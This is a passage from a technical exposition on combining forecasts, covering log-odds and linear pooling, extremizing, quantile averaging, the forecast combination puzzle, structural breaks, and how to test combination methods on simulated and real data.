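The 94% comes from Bayes' rule. A positive signal is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Two positive signals are therefore sixteen times as likely, and odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 16/17. The average Brier score is 0.160 for each forecaster alone, 0.131 for the linear pool, and 0.118 for the correct combination, so the linear pool achieves about two thirds of the possible gain.

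If both forecasters see the same signal, they always agree, and the event happens in 80% of the cases where they both say 80%. The combined forecast should then be 80%, and anything higher is overconfident. But the aggregator (whoever combines the forecasts) receives the same two numbers whether the forecasters saw the same signal or different ones. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, make the same point with a coin drawn from a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters who each see a toss land heads both put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they watched the same toss and 4/5 if they watched different ones.

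Even knowing that the forecasters' information is independent isn't enough to determine the right combined forecast. Satopää and colleagues give an example with four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D. One forecaster learns only whether the situation is one of A and B, and the other learns only whether it is one of A and C, so their information is independent. Suppose the event has probability 0.8 in A, 0.6 in B and C, and 0 in D. In situation A, both forecasters say 70%, and the right answer is 80%. Now change the probabilities to 1 in A, 0.4 in B and C, and 0.2 in D. Every forecast stays the same and every pair of forecasts is as frequent as before, but when both forecasters say 70%, the event is now certain.

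A long record of forecasts can narrow the range of possible probabilities, even without any outcomes. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two calibrated weather forecasters. One forecasts a 1/3 chance of rain on each day of the first two thirds of a period and 2/3 after that. The other forecasts 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 after that. For both to be calibrated, it must rain on two thirds of the days in the first and last thirds and never in the middle third. The linear pool gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 for the first, middle and last thirds.

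Calibration does not usually determine the answer so completely. In the example with a 50% base rate, the two forecasters agree in 68% of cases. An aggregator who knows this and knows that both are calibrated can conclude only that the event happens between 88% and 100% of the time when both say 80%. Guo and colleagues therefore look for the decision rule with the best guaranteed payoff over all the possibilities that calibration leaves open. An aggregator who also has outcomes could count how often the event follows each combination of forecasts. But ten forecasters who each choose among ten probabilities can produce ten billion combinations, so this works only for small groups. It also works only while the overlap between the forecasters stays the same.

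### Adding and averaging log-odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 80% has odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.39. Log-odds are convenient because evidence adds up in them. Let L₀ be the log-odds of the base rate, L̄ the average log-odds of n forecasts, and L the log-odds of the combination. Then a whole family of combinations has the form

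L = L₀ + d × (L̄ − L₀).

With d = 1, this is log-odds averaging, or the logarithmic pool. With d = n, it adds up every forecaster's evidence, which is correct if the signals are independent given the outcome. Any d above 1 extremizes, moving the combination away from the base rate. For the two forecasters at 80%, d = 1 gives 80% and d = 2 gives 94%.

The base rate matters as much as the overlap. If the two forecasters have independent signals and both say 80% about an event with a base rate of 20%, each has seen strong evidence, and the combined forecast is 98.5%. If the base rate is 80%, neither has learned anything, and the combined forecast is 80%.

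Log-odds averaging and the linear pool give the same result when all the forecasters agree, but they can differ widely otherwise. For forecasts of 1% and 50%, the linear pool gives 25.5% and log-odds averaging gives 9.1%. Moving from 50% to 1% takes evidence that is 99 times as likely if the event won't happen as if it will, and the linear pool discounts most of that evidence. Log-odds averaging gives it much more influence, which is dangerous if the forecaster is merely overconfident. A single forecast of 0% makes the log-odds average 0%, whatever the other forecasts are. Satopää and colleagues add that log-odds averaging does not produce calibrated forecasts either.

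Of the assumptions here, real forecasters are most likely to violate independence given the outcome. Their information overlaps, so adding up their evidence counts some of it many times. With a base rate of 50%, ten forecasts of 70% would combine to 99.98%.

### The partial-information model

In their set-up for point forecasts, Elliott and Liao treat disagreement as noise, which averaging reduces. Satopää and colleagues attribute disagreement to differences in what forecasters know. Averaging then dilutes each forecaster's private information with the views of people who lack it.

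In their model, the event happens if the total of many small pieces of evidence, some positive and others negative, is above zero, which gives a base rate of 50%. Each forecaster sees the total of only some of the pieces and reports the correct probability given that total. In the symmetric version, every forecaster sees a fraction δ of the evidence, and any two forecasters have a fraction λ of their evidence in common.

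The best combination of N forecasts then has a simple formula. Let z be the point on the standard normal curve with a given probability below it, so that z is 0.84 for 80%. The z of the combination is the average z of the forecasts multiplied by

γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), with γ = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ).

Here γ acts as an effective number of forecasters. It equals N if their evidence doesn't overlap and 1 if they all see the same evidence. The table applies the formula to two forecasters who both say 80% and each see 30% of the evidence.

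| Share of their evidence in common | Best combination |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98.7% |
| 25% | 94.1% |
| 50% | 88.7% |
| 75% | 84.0% |
| 100% | 80.0% |

If the forecasters' information doesn't overlap, the combined probability is higher than the 94% from the two independent signals, because each forecaster knows a different part of what determines the outcome, while those signals were only noisy tests of it.

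Satopää and colleagues also compare the average z with the probability that someone who had seen all the forecasters' evidence would give. Unless the forecasters all have the same information, that probability is more likely than not to be further from 50% than the average is, on the same side. A small amount of extremizing is therefore more likely to help than to harm a given forecast. The right amount tends to rise with the number of forecasters and how much each knows, and to fall as they share more information. This fits what Satopää and colleagues report from geopolitical forecasting, where extremizing has generally helped, but teams of the best forecasters, who work together, need little of it.

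To use the model on a single question, the aggregator has to estimate δ and λ from the forecasts. Forecasts far from 50% suggest well-informed forecasters, and similar forecasts suggest shared evidence. If two forecasters both say 80%, the most likely λ is 1 (complete overlap), so the estimated combination stays at 80%, even if they used entirely separate evidence.

The model assumes that forecasters are calibrated, and this is again the assumption most likely to fail. Satopää and colleagues accept that people without expertise typically aren't calibrated. They say an aggregator could replace each forecast with how often events given that forecast have happened in the past, but that this requires a long history of forecasts and outcomes, and forecasters whose habits don't change.

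### Extremizing without knowing the overlap

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, ask how much an aggregator should extremize when the overlap in forecasters' information is unknown. They look for a rule with a good worst-case guarantee for squared error, without assuming a particular distribution of information. They compare each rule with someone who has seen every forecaster's signal and knows how the signals relate to the outcome, and measure the share of that person's improvement on the base rate that the rule achieves.

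Without some restriction on the forecasters' information, no combination rule can guarantee anything. Suppose two forecasters each see a private coin toss, and the event happens if the tosses differ. Each forecaster says 50% whatever they see, although the two tosses together determine whether the event happens.

Neyman and Roughgarden rule out such cases with a condition called projective substitutes. Suppose one group of forecasters predicts another group's estimate, and then both groups learn one more forecaster's signal. For any two groups, the prediction must not become less accurate on average. Loosely, new information must not widen the gap between groups' views. The condition implies the more familiar idea of diminishing returns, in which each new signal is worth less the more signals one already has. The condition fails in the coin example. Before the announcement, the first forecaster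 can predict perfectly that the second will say 50%. After both learn the first forecaster's toss, the second knows the outcome and the first still doesn't, so the first can no longer predict the second's estimate perfectly.

Under this condition, they recommend taking the simple average and moving it away from the base rate:

combination = base rate + d × (average − base rate), with d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1).

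The factor d is 1.29 for two forecasters and about 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of forecasters grows. With ten forecasters, picking one at random guarantees 10% of the possible improvement, the simple average guarantees about 18%, and the extremized average guarantees about 23%.

The extremizing factor of 1.62 is a compromise between cases where forecasters have different information and cases where they have the same information. Suppose the quantity to forecast is the sum of ten normally distributed signals. If each forecaster sees a different signal, the best factor is 10. The simple average achieves 19% of the possible improvement, and a factor of 1.62 raises this to 30%. If all ten signals are the same, the simple average is already perfect, and extremizing by 1.62 reduces the improvement from 100% to 61%. Extremizing by 1.62 gives a better guarantee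 because it improves the worst case, but it would make the forecast worse for an aggregator whose forecasters all rely on the same source.

For two forecasters, Neyman and Roughgarden prove that no other rule has a better guarantee. For larger groups, a different fixed factor might have a better guarantee. With ten forecasters, for example, a factor of 1.62 guarantees 23%, and they show that no fixed factor can guarantee more than 33%.

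The theorem covers estimates of any numerical quantity, but its formula can give impossible values for probabilities. If ten forecasters all say 70% and the base rate is 50%, the formula gives 50% + 1.62 × 20%, or about 82%. If they all say 90%, it gives 115%. Applying the same factor to log-odds avoids this, giving about 80% for the 70% forecasts and 97% for the 90% forecasts, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to log-odds.

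Extremizing can move a forecast away from the nearer of 0 and 1. If the base rate is 90% and ten forecasters say 70%, they have all seen evidence against the event, and the log-odds version moves the combination down to 50%. An aggregator who assumed a base rate of 50% would move it up to 80%.

The least plausible assumption about real forecasters is that they all start from the same base rate, which the aggregator also knows, and adjust it correctly for what they have seen. For questions such as whether a particular government will fall this year, forecasters may disagree about the base rate, and there may be no obvious way to choose one.

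### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

Forecasts of a quantity such as demand can be whole distributions, and there are two common ways to average them. The linear pool averages the probabilities that demand will be below each level. Quantile averaging averages the levels of demand that correspond to each probability. In the shop, the model gives a 90% chance that demand will be below 110.3 and the manager gives a 90% chance that it will be below 130.3, so quantile averaging puts the 90% point at 120.3.

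| | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 110 | 110 |
| Standard deviation | 12.8 | 8 |
| Middle 80% of the distribution | 93.3 to 126.7 | 99.7 to 120.3 |
| Chance of demand above 125 | 13% | 3% |
| Shape | Two peaks, near 100 and 120 | Normal, with one peak at 110 |

As Wang and colleagues explain, quantile averaging and the linear pool always have the same mean, and quantile averaging of normal distributions always gives another normal distribution. Its standard deviation is the average of the components' standard deviations. The linear pool's variance is the average of the components' variances plus the variance of their means. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) gives an example with two normal distributions that have means of 1 and 3 and standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.5. The combined standard deviation is 0.375 with quantile averaging and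 1.08 with the linear pool.

The linear pool is the right choice if one of the forecasters is right and the shop has no idea which. Quantile averaging makes more sense if each forecaster is partly right, so that demand tends to fall between their forecasts.

In 2013, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler compared quantile averaging with the linear pool and, according to Wang and colleagues, attributed the good performance of quantile averaging partly to its sharper forecasts, while the linear pool is generally underconfident. Krüger shows that if the components' actual scores match the scores their forecasts imply, quantile averaging is also underconfident but never implies more uncertainty than the linear pool. Krüger's result holds for the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score for whole distributions, where lower is better. It requires both methods to use the same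 fixed weights and the outcome to have some chance of falling between the components' quantiles.

Quantile averaging still doesn't restore calibration. In one of Krüger's examples, the outcome is the sum of three independent factors and some noise, and each of three calibrated forecasters knows one factor. The simple average of their means has an MSE of 2.83, but the average variance is 4.17 for the linear pool and 3.5 for quantile averaging, so both are too wide. In his simulations of this case, the best single forecaster had a CRPS of 1.05, the linear pool 0.96 and quantile averaging 0.95. A forecaster who knew all three factors would have had 0.68, so the forecasters could have gained much more by sharing their information than by choosing the better way to average.

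### When the components are overconfident

The comparison above depends on the forecasters being honest about their uncertainty, the condition real forecasters are most likely to break. Suppose the shop's two forecasters always give distributions with a standard deviation of 8 (a variance of 64), and the spread between their means averages 16. The linear pool then has an average variance of 80, and quantile averaging has a variance of 64. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the MSE of the combined mean is 16 lower than the average MSE of the two forecasters. For the combination to have the right width, its variance should match the MSE of the combined mean.

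| Average MSE of the two forecasters | MSE of the combined mean | Variance of linear pool | Variance of quantile averaging | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (as their forecasts imply) | 48 | 80 | 64 | Quantile averaging |
| 80 | 64 | 80 | 64 | Quantile averaging |
| 96 | 80 | 80 | 64 | Linear pool |
| 120 | 104 | 80 | 64 | Linear pool |

If the forecasters are honest, both methods produce forecasts that are too wide, but quantile averaging is closer to the right width. If the forecasters' average MSE is 96, the linear pool has the right variance, even though neither forecaster does. This requires only modest overconfidence, since typical errors are then 9.8 units where the forecasts imply 8. If the average MSE is higher, both combinations are too narrow, but the linear pool is less so. When the forecasters have equal standard deviations, the two methods are equally far off if the average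 MSE exceeds the stated variance by one and a half times the spread.

The theorem about the linear pool is therefore a reason to use it when the component forecasts are too narrow, as those from weather and epidemic models often are. Gneiting and Ranjan say that the extra width helps explain why linear pools have done so well in practice. They also prove that a linear pool cannot be narrower, relative to the outcomes, than its narrowest component, so it cannot correct components that are all too wide. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, regard the choice between the two methods as an empirical question for each application, and propose a method that lies between them.

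Overconfidence undermines extremizing in the same way. Suppose the base rate is 50% and two forecasters both say 80% when each one's evidence justifies only 70%. If their signals are independent, the right combination is 84%. The linear pool gives 80%, which is nearly correct, while adding up their evidence as if they were calibrated gives 94%. If they share one signal, the right answer is 70%, so the aggregator should move their average towards the base rate.

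## Relaxing the assumptions: analysis and simulation

Overconfidence is only one way in which real forecasters depart from the theorems' assumptions. Researchers can study each departure by changing one assumption at a time and working out the consequences, either with algebra or by simulation, in which a computer generates thousands of artificial records with properties they have chosen. With point forecasts, the obvious assumption to drop first is that the person combining them knows the optimal weights.

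### Weights estimated from past errors

The standard derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers, and practitioners then replace them with estimates. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues argue in *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016) that deriving the weights separately from estimating them causes the puzzle. An estimated weight varies with the data, so the combination has properties that the fixed-weight formulas leave out.

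Combining two unbiased forecasts can produce a biased one when the weights vary. The bias equals the covariance between the weight on one forecast and the amount by which that forecast exceeds the other. Suppose the weight on the shop's model is 0.7 in months when the model forecasts 10 units more than the manager, and 0.3 in months when it forecasts 10 units less. If the two kinds of month are equally common, the combination is 2 units too high on average, although neither forecast is biased. This can happen when the forecasts and the weights come from the same data.

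Random weights also usually raise the variance. If the weight is independent of the forecasts and right on average, the extra MSE is the weight's variance multiplied by D, the mean squared difference between the forecasts. For the earlier pair of forecasts, with error variances of 16 and 25 and a correlation of 0.5, D is 21. A standard deviation of about 0.21 in the weight then cancels the gain over the simple average, and a noisier weight can make the combination worse than the better forecast alone.

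Claeskens and colleagues checked the size of these effects by simulating series in which each value depends on the previous two. One forecast used the latest value and the other used the value before it. They estimated the weights from 30 past observations and set the forecasts' coefficients to their true values, so any extra error came from the weights. They repeated each experiment a million times. The table shows three of their cases. "Inverse-MSE weights" are proportional to one over each forecast's past MSE and ignore correlations.

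| Error variances of the two forecasts | Simple average | Inverse-MSE weights | Estimated optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 and 1.33 | 1.222 | 1.224 | 1.269 |
| 1.96 and 1.49 | 1.464 | 1.441 | 1.464 |
| 5.26 and 2.32 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

When the forecasts were equally accurate, estimating the optimal weights raised the error by almost 4%, while using inverse-MSE weights barely raised it. When one forecast was much worse, estimation cut the error by about 15%. Most of that reduction came from not averaging in the poor forecast, since the better one alone had an error variance of 2.32. The bias was negligible in every case, so the added error came from the variance of the weights.

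This design follows Smith and Wallis's *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2009). As Qian and colleagues summarise that paper, the estimated weight is often further from the true optimum than equal weights are. Smith and Wallis therefore expected the simple average to win when the optimal weights are close to equal. They advised anyone estimating weights to ignore the correlations between forecast errors, because estimating them adds more noise than it removes. They also re-examined an example of the puzzle from Stock and Watson's work and judged that the simple average's advantage there had "no practical significance". Estimation error may therefore explain why sophisticated weights fail to beat the simple average, without making them much worse than it.

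### Whether the gain can cover the cost

Elliott and Liao put the potential gain and the cost of estimation on the same scale. Weights for m forecasts that must sum to one require m − 1 estimates, and in a stable setting each estimate adds about 1/T of the optimal MSE, where T is the number of past periods. The expected MSE is therefore

optimal MSE × (1 + (m − 1)/T).

Estimated weights beat the simple average only if the simple average's MSE exceeds the optimal MSE by a proportion larger than (m − 1)/T, which is 7% with eight forecasts and 100 periods. In the example with error variances of 16 and 25, the potential gain is 6.7% of the optimal MSE and estimating the weights adds 1/T of the optimal MSE, so 15 past periods would be enough to break even.

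The three forecasters in each of Elliott and Liao's 6,648 survey groups had more than 40 quarters in common, so the loss from estimating the weights is about 5%. Estimated weights and the simple average each did better on new data roughly half the time, as one would expect if the potential gain were usually close to that loss. When Elliott and Liao repeated the comparison on artificial data with 100 past periods, the simple average did better in 50% to 54% of cases.

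They then asked how badly the simple average could do in a pool that resembles the survey. They assumed that every forecaster's noise has the same variance, that no two forecasters have negatively correlated noise, and that no optimal weight is negative. The worst such pool contains a useful group, whose members' noise is unrelated, and a redundant group of near-duplicates. Each redundant forecast behaves like the average of the useful ones with extra noise added. The optimal weights are equal within the useful group and zero in the redundant group.

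The table gives their results for eight forecasts, with an unforeseeable shock of variance 1, forecaster noise of variance 1, and 100 past periods.

| Useful forecasts out of eight | Known optimal weights | Estimated weights | Simple average | Best past subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.500 | 1.614 | 1.734 | 1.530 |
| 5 | 1.200 | 1.293 | 1.303 | 1.263 |
| 7 | 1.143 | 1.230 | 1.156 | 1.214 |

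The loss from estimating the weights is just under 8% in every row, slightly more than the formula predicts. The loss from simple averaging ranges from 1% with seven useful forecasts to 16% with two. The last column shows a method that Elliott and Liao propose, which searches for the group of forecasts whose simple average had the lowest past MSE. It does well here partly because the optimal combination in this design is also a simple average of a subset of the forecasts. Elliott and Liao regard the top row as unrealistic, because a user would notice that six of the eight forecasts were nearly the same.

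Less extreme pools offer smaller gains. When Elliott and Liao drew correlations at random under the same restrictions, the eight-forecast pools had an average MSE of 1.385 with known weights, 1.490 with estimated weights and 1.407 with the simple average. For seven forecasts, the potential gain was smaller than the accuracy lost by estimating the weights in nearly all cases with 100 periods and in 90% of cases with 200.

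The result depends heavily on ruling out negative optimal weights. Without that restriction, estimated weights beat the simple average in seven-forecast pools, with an average MSE of 1.398 against 1.469; known weights gave 1.313. The survey data support similar variances and positive correlations, but they do not show that the optimal weights are non-negative. The formula for the MSE added by estimating weights implies that the simple average would match estimated weights in these pools if the record had only about 50 periods, and many survey forecasters have fewer quarters than that in common.

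The assumption of equal variances suits a pool from which someone has already removed the weak forecasts. Qian and colleagues simulated this screening by building 20 regression models of different sizes and combining only some share of the best. One combination method was AFTER, a relative of the exponential-weights rule that tries to match the best component, and another was an unrestricted regression of outcomes on forecasts. When they kept the best 80% of the models, AFTER's error was 5.5% below that of the simple average and the regression's was 15% above. When they kept only the best 10%, both errors were within 2% of the simple average's. Researchers who screen carefully before combining will therefore tend to find that the weights hardly matter.

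In *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, Elliott (2011) shows that a larger unforeseeable shock to the outcome leaves the optimal weights unchanged but reduces the benefit of using them. The simulation used three forecasters with noise variances of 1, 5 and 5, whose optimal weights are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. It re-estimated the weights over time using between 40 and 80 observations.

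| Standard deviation of the shock | Extra MSE of the simple average over estimated weights | Share of samples in which a test rejects equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.2% | 100% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 85% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 56% |
| 4 | −0.4% | 36% |
| 7 | −2.5% | 18% |

At a standard deviation of 4, the true optimal weights would still improve on the simple average by about 3%, but the error from estimating them offsets that gain. A test can therefore correctly find that the optimal weights are unequal even when using estimates of them brings no gain. Elliott suggests that this is most likely for long horizons and for series such as exchange rates.

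### When the error variance changes

The analysis so far assumes that each forecaster's accuracy is constant. Suppose instead that forecaster A's error variance is 1 in calm periods and 9 in turbulent ones, while B's is always 4. The two kinds of period are equally common, and the forecasters' errors are uncorrelated. A's average variance is 5, so the best constant weight on A is 4/(5 + 4), or 4/9.

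| Method | MSE in calm periods | MSE in turbulent periods | Overall MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.00 | 9.00 | 5.00 |
| B alone | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Simple average | 1.25 | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| Best constant weights | 1.43 | 3.01 | 2.22 |
| Weights that follow the regime | 0.80 | 2.77 | 1.78 |

The theorem about optimal weights still holds, since no other constant weights have a lower overall MSE. But the combination is worse than A alone in calm periods, so "never worse than the best component" is true only on average over both regimes. The best constant weights also improve on the simple average by little more than 1%. If the variances were constant at their average values, estimated weights would need about 80 past periods of data to match the simple average. With these changing variances and normal errors within each regime, they need about 118, because the turbulent periods dominate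 the estimate.

Weights that follow the regime put 4/5 on A in calm periods and 4/13 in turbulent ones, and they cut the overall MSE by 20%. But the shop has to recognise the regime before it forecasts. Using the calm weights in a turbulent period gives an MSE of 5.92, and using the turbulent weights in a calm period gives 2.01. The shop must identify the regime correctly about 80% of the time to beat the best constant weights, unless it allows for its uncertainty by choosing less extreme weights.

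Changing variance causes a further problem for methods that average regression models fitted to the same data. The weights that best fit past data favour the largest model, because extra coefficients always improve the fit. In *Least Squares Model Averaging* (2007), Bruce Hansen corrects for this with a criterion named after the statistician Colin Mallows. It adds a penalty to the sum of squared residuals:

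penalty = 2 × error variance × average number of coefficients, weighted by the models' weights.

Hansen proved that as the sample grows, the squared error of the resulting average approaches the lowest achievable with any permitted weights. His proof assumes that the error variance is constant. A coefficient picks up noise from the observations that determine it, so the right penalty depends on how noisy those observations are.

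Suppose the shop has 20 months of data. In the four holiday months, demand was 20, 4, 4 and 4 units above normal, and in the other sixteen the squared deviations from normal averaged 7. One model predicts normal demand every month, and the other adds a holiday effect, estimated at 8 units. The holiday model's residual variance over all 20 months is 16, so the Mallows criterion gives that model a weight of 0.94. But the variance within the holiday months, the only ones that determine the estimated effect, is 64. A penalty that used 64 would give the model a weight of 0.75.

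Hansen and Jeffrey Racine's *Jackknife Model Averaging* (2012) chooses the weights another way. The method leaves out one observation, refits every model to the rest, and forecasts the missing value. After doing this for every observation, it chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors of the combined forecasts. When the shop leaves out the month with a value of 20, the estimated holiday effect falls to 4, and when it leaves out a month with a value of 4, the estimate rises to 9.3. The forecasts of the missing months are therefore poor, and the holiday model's weight is 0.69. The method doesn't need a variance estimate, and Hansen and Racine proved a similar optimality result for errors whose variance differs between observations.

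Their result still concerns a single set of weights for all cases, in large samples of independent observations. In the two-regime example, its target would be the constant weight of 4/9, which does not capture the larger gain from changing the weight with the regime.

### Structural breaks

A change in the average level of a variable can do more harm than a change in its variance, because it makes forecasts consistently too high or too low. Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, study an outcome that depends on two variables, w and z, and two forecasting models that each omit one of them. In their simulation, they fit the models to 20 observations, and the average level of z then jumps just before the forecast. The table gives the MSEs for the case where w normally varies more than z.

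| Scenario | Model using z | Model using w | Simple average | Estimated optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jump, w and z positively correlated | 1.20 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Jump of one standard deviation | 2.52 | 1.64 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Jump of two standard deviations | 6.50 | 4.64 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Jump of one standard deviation, w and z negatively correlated | 2.54 | 1.64 | 1.94 | 1.49 |

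The simple average loses little accuracy in the second and third rows because the two models err in opposite directions. The model that uses w omits z, so its forecast is too low when z jumps. The model that uses z forecasts too high because z and w rose together in the past, so its coefficient on z reflects the effects of both. With equal weights the two biases almost cancel. Weights estimated before the jump are larger for the model that uses w, which was more accurate then, so they cancel less of the bias.

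This protection depends on the correlation. In the last row, both models forecast too low, and the simple average is worse than the better of them. Hendry and Clements also point out that when the outcome shifts after the forecasts are made, all the models usually miss in the same direction, and no weighting can help much.

The same paper warns that other remedies can work better than combining. It revisits an example from Bates and Granger, who used linear and exponential trends to forecast the output of Britain's gas, electricity and water industries from 1950 to 1965. The exponential trend alone had a sum of squared errors of 84.4, and a combination with a weight of 0.16 on the linear trend, chosen with hindsight, had 78.8. Once Hendry and Clements corrected each forecast for its past bias, the exponential trend alone had 77.0, and adding any of the linear trend made it worse. Forecasting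 the change from the previous year instead of the level reduced the exponential trend's figure to 59.0. Much of the apparent gain from combining came from partly correcting biases that a simpler method could remove.

Estimating weights from recent data only is another common response to breaks. Qian and colleagues tested it on a simulated series whose dynamics changed twice in 150 periods. They combined forecasts from six autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own past values. The table gives each method's error relative to that of the simple average, so a figure below 1 means the method was more accurate than the simple average.

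| Data used for the weights | Regression | Inverse-MSE weights | AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past periods | 1.026 | 1.005 | 1.047 |
| Last 40 periods | 1.060 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| Last 20 periods | 1.64 | 0.980 | 0.952 |

The cautious methods did better with a shorter window. The regression, which must estimate a coefficient for every forecast, did much worse, although its result for the shortest window varied widely between simulated series.

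### Several kinds of instability

*The Robustness of Forecast Combination in Unstable Environments* (Zhao, 2015) compares combination methods across a wider range of violations. Most simulations generate forecasts from misspecified models, which makes it hard to know how accurate each forecast will be. Zhao generates the errors directly, as the sum of a common shock, a bias and individual noise, so each component can change independently. The results for 30 forecasters, again relative to the simple average, differ sharply between scenarios.

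| Scenario | Inverse-MSE weights | AFTER | Last period's best forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, constant biases | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| Large biases that change once | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| No bias, noise variances that change once | 0.97 | 1.89 | 3.54 |
| No bias, noise variances that change three times | 0.98 | 2.53 | 3.55 |

AFTER did best of these three when the differences between forecasters were large and permanent. However, it calculates each new weight from the old one, so errors from before a break continue to influence it. Immediately after the change in biases, its relative error rose by more than 30%, against 4% for inverse-MSE weights. Using a shorter window to estimate the variances hardly helped, and Zhao recommends making the weights equal again from time to time.

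In the worst scenarios, AFTER had several times the error of the simple average, partly because individual noise is independent across Zhao's simulated forecasters, so averaging removes nearly all of it. If the noise has a variance of 6 and the common shock a variance of 1, the simple average of 30 forecasters has an MSE of 1.2, while a rule that settles on one forecaster has an MSE of 7. The survey forecasters that Elliott and Liao studied have strongly correlated errors, so a rule that concentrates on a few of them would lose far less. The ranking of the methods is more likely to carry over to real data than the size of the gaps between them.

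Zhao also simulated large shocks that hit all forecasters at once. These shocks do not change which forecasters are better, but they make it harder to tell. Only inverse-MSE weights consistently beat the simple average under these shocks, by a few percentage points. Occasional outliers harmed performance-based weights more when they came from good forecasters than from poor ones.

The practical advice is to estimate fewer weights. Zhao sorts forecasters into five groups by past accuracy, averages within each group, and estimates weights only for the group averages. In a real-time trial on the US survey, leaving out the grouping step raised the MSE by 9.1% on average.

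### From simulated to real series

A simulation can isolate causes in a way real data cannot. If two sets of artificial records differ only in that z jumps in one, the jump must have caused the change in ranking. Researchers can also repeat a simulation until even tiny differences are clear, whereas accuracy tests on a real record often lack the power to detect gains of a few per cent.

A simulation cannot diagnose a particular series. Suppose the shop's manager has made unusually large errors over six months. The manager's forecasts may have become more variable, which calls for a lower weight; they may have become biased, which calls for a correction to the forecasts; or two freak months may account for everything, which calls for no change. Six errors are rarely enough to tell these possibilities apart.

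*Forecast combinations in a DSGE-VAR lab* (Costantini, Gunter and Kunst, 2014) generates realistic artificial economies from a detailed macroeconomic model and forecasts their output with four simpler models, using between 10,000 and 50,000 simulated samples for each sample size. Inverse-MSE weights generally beat the simple average, but by less than 1% one quarter ahead. The advantage grew with the horizon. Discarding models whose forecasts added nothing to the others also helped in larger samples.

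Costantini and colleagues then ran the same methods on US data from 1955 to 2013, and the simple average did best. This reversal is weak evidence on its own, since none of the differences one quarter ahead were statistically significant. They attribute it to irregularities in the real economy that even their elaborate model does not reproduce. In the artificial economies, one of the four forecasting models captured most of the dynamics once it had enough data, so giving it more weight improved the combined forecast. In the US data, no model was clearly better than the rest, and the inverse-MSE weights stayed close to 25% each.

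## How a gain is tested on real data

In a simulation, researchers know the optimal weights because they chose the variances and correlations. With real forecasts, they have a single record from an unknown process, so they have to make most of the important decisions before seeing any results.

### The promise and its conditions

A test starts with writing down what the theorem compares and under which conditions, because some theorems cannot fail on real data. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity holds for any numbers, and the regret bounds hold for any sequence of losses within the stated range. If a backtest (a re-run of the rule over past dates) seems to contradict one of them, the code has a bug or a loss fell outside the range. For these theorems, real data can show only whether the guaranteed gain is large enough to matter.

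The theorem about optimal weights assumes that the variances and correlations of the forecast errors are known, so estimated weights can do worse than the simple average without refuting it. Tests on real data can show how much of the theoretical gain remains when the variances and correlations change and the tester has to estimate the weights.

Past errors provide some evidence about the conditions, but a short record leaves a lot of uncertainty. The table assumes 40 quarters of data and approximately normal errors.

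| Condition | What to check | What 40 quarters cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Average error | A bias of up to about 1.5, if the errors have a standard deviation of 5 |
| No serial correlation | Correlation of each error with the one before | Correlations of up to about 0.3 |
| Constant variance | Error variance in each half of the record | One half having up to 2.5 times the variance of the other |
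| Known error correlations | Correlation between forecasters' errors | Anything from 0.65 to 0.89, if the estimate is 0.8 |
| Calibration | How often events given 70% happen | A true frequency 14 points higher or lower, even if all 40 forecasts were 70% |

The uncertainty about correlations is especially a problem when estimating weights. If two forecasts have error variances of 16 and 25, the optimal weight on the better forecast is 0.80 when the correlation between their errors is 0.65, and 1.33 when it is 0.89.

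Forecasts made several periods ahead have serially correlated errors even when nothing is wrong, because a shock in March adds to the error of every forecast made before March for the following months. In forecasts made one period ahead, serially correlated errors usually mean that the forecaster has left some information unused. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, recommend the Ljung-Box test, which checks several lags at once.

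### Benchmarks fixed in advance

A combination should be compared with at least the simple average, the component with the best record as of the forecast date, and a forecast of no change. Hewamalage and colleagues stress the no-change forecast because no method can beat it, except by luck, on a random walk, a series whose changes are unpredictable. For seasonal data, the equivalent forecast is the value from the same season a year earlier.

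Whether a combination method shows a gain can depend on which other methods it is compared with. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), which combines forecasts of the return on shares over safe assets, treats equal weights and estimated optimal weights as two extremes and allows the optimal weights to be negative. A test of only those two methods would leave out cautious ones such as inverse-MSE weights, which did well in simulations.

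The tester should also choose the loss function in advance and fit every method to it. Squared error favours forecasts of the mean, while absolute error favours forecasts of the median. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that score all methods on absolute error but train only the proposed method to minimise it.

Trying many methods creates a similar problem. If a tester compares 20 methods with the simple average and none is truly better, independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate each still have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" gain.

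### A backtest with separate data

In a rolling backtest, the tester picks a past date, fits everything to earlier data, makes a forecast, moves forward one period and repeats. The fitting window can grow with each step or stay at a fixed length by dropping the oldest observations. A growing window suits short series, while a fixed one adapts better to change. Testing on a single forecast date gives much weaker evidence, since the errors may reflect unusual conditions at that time.

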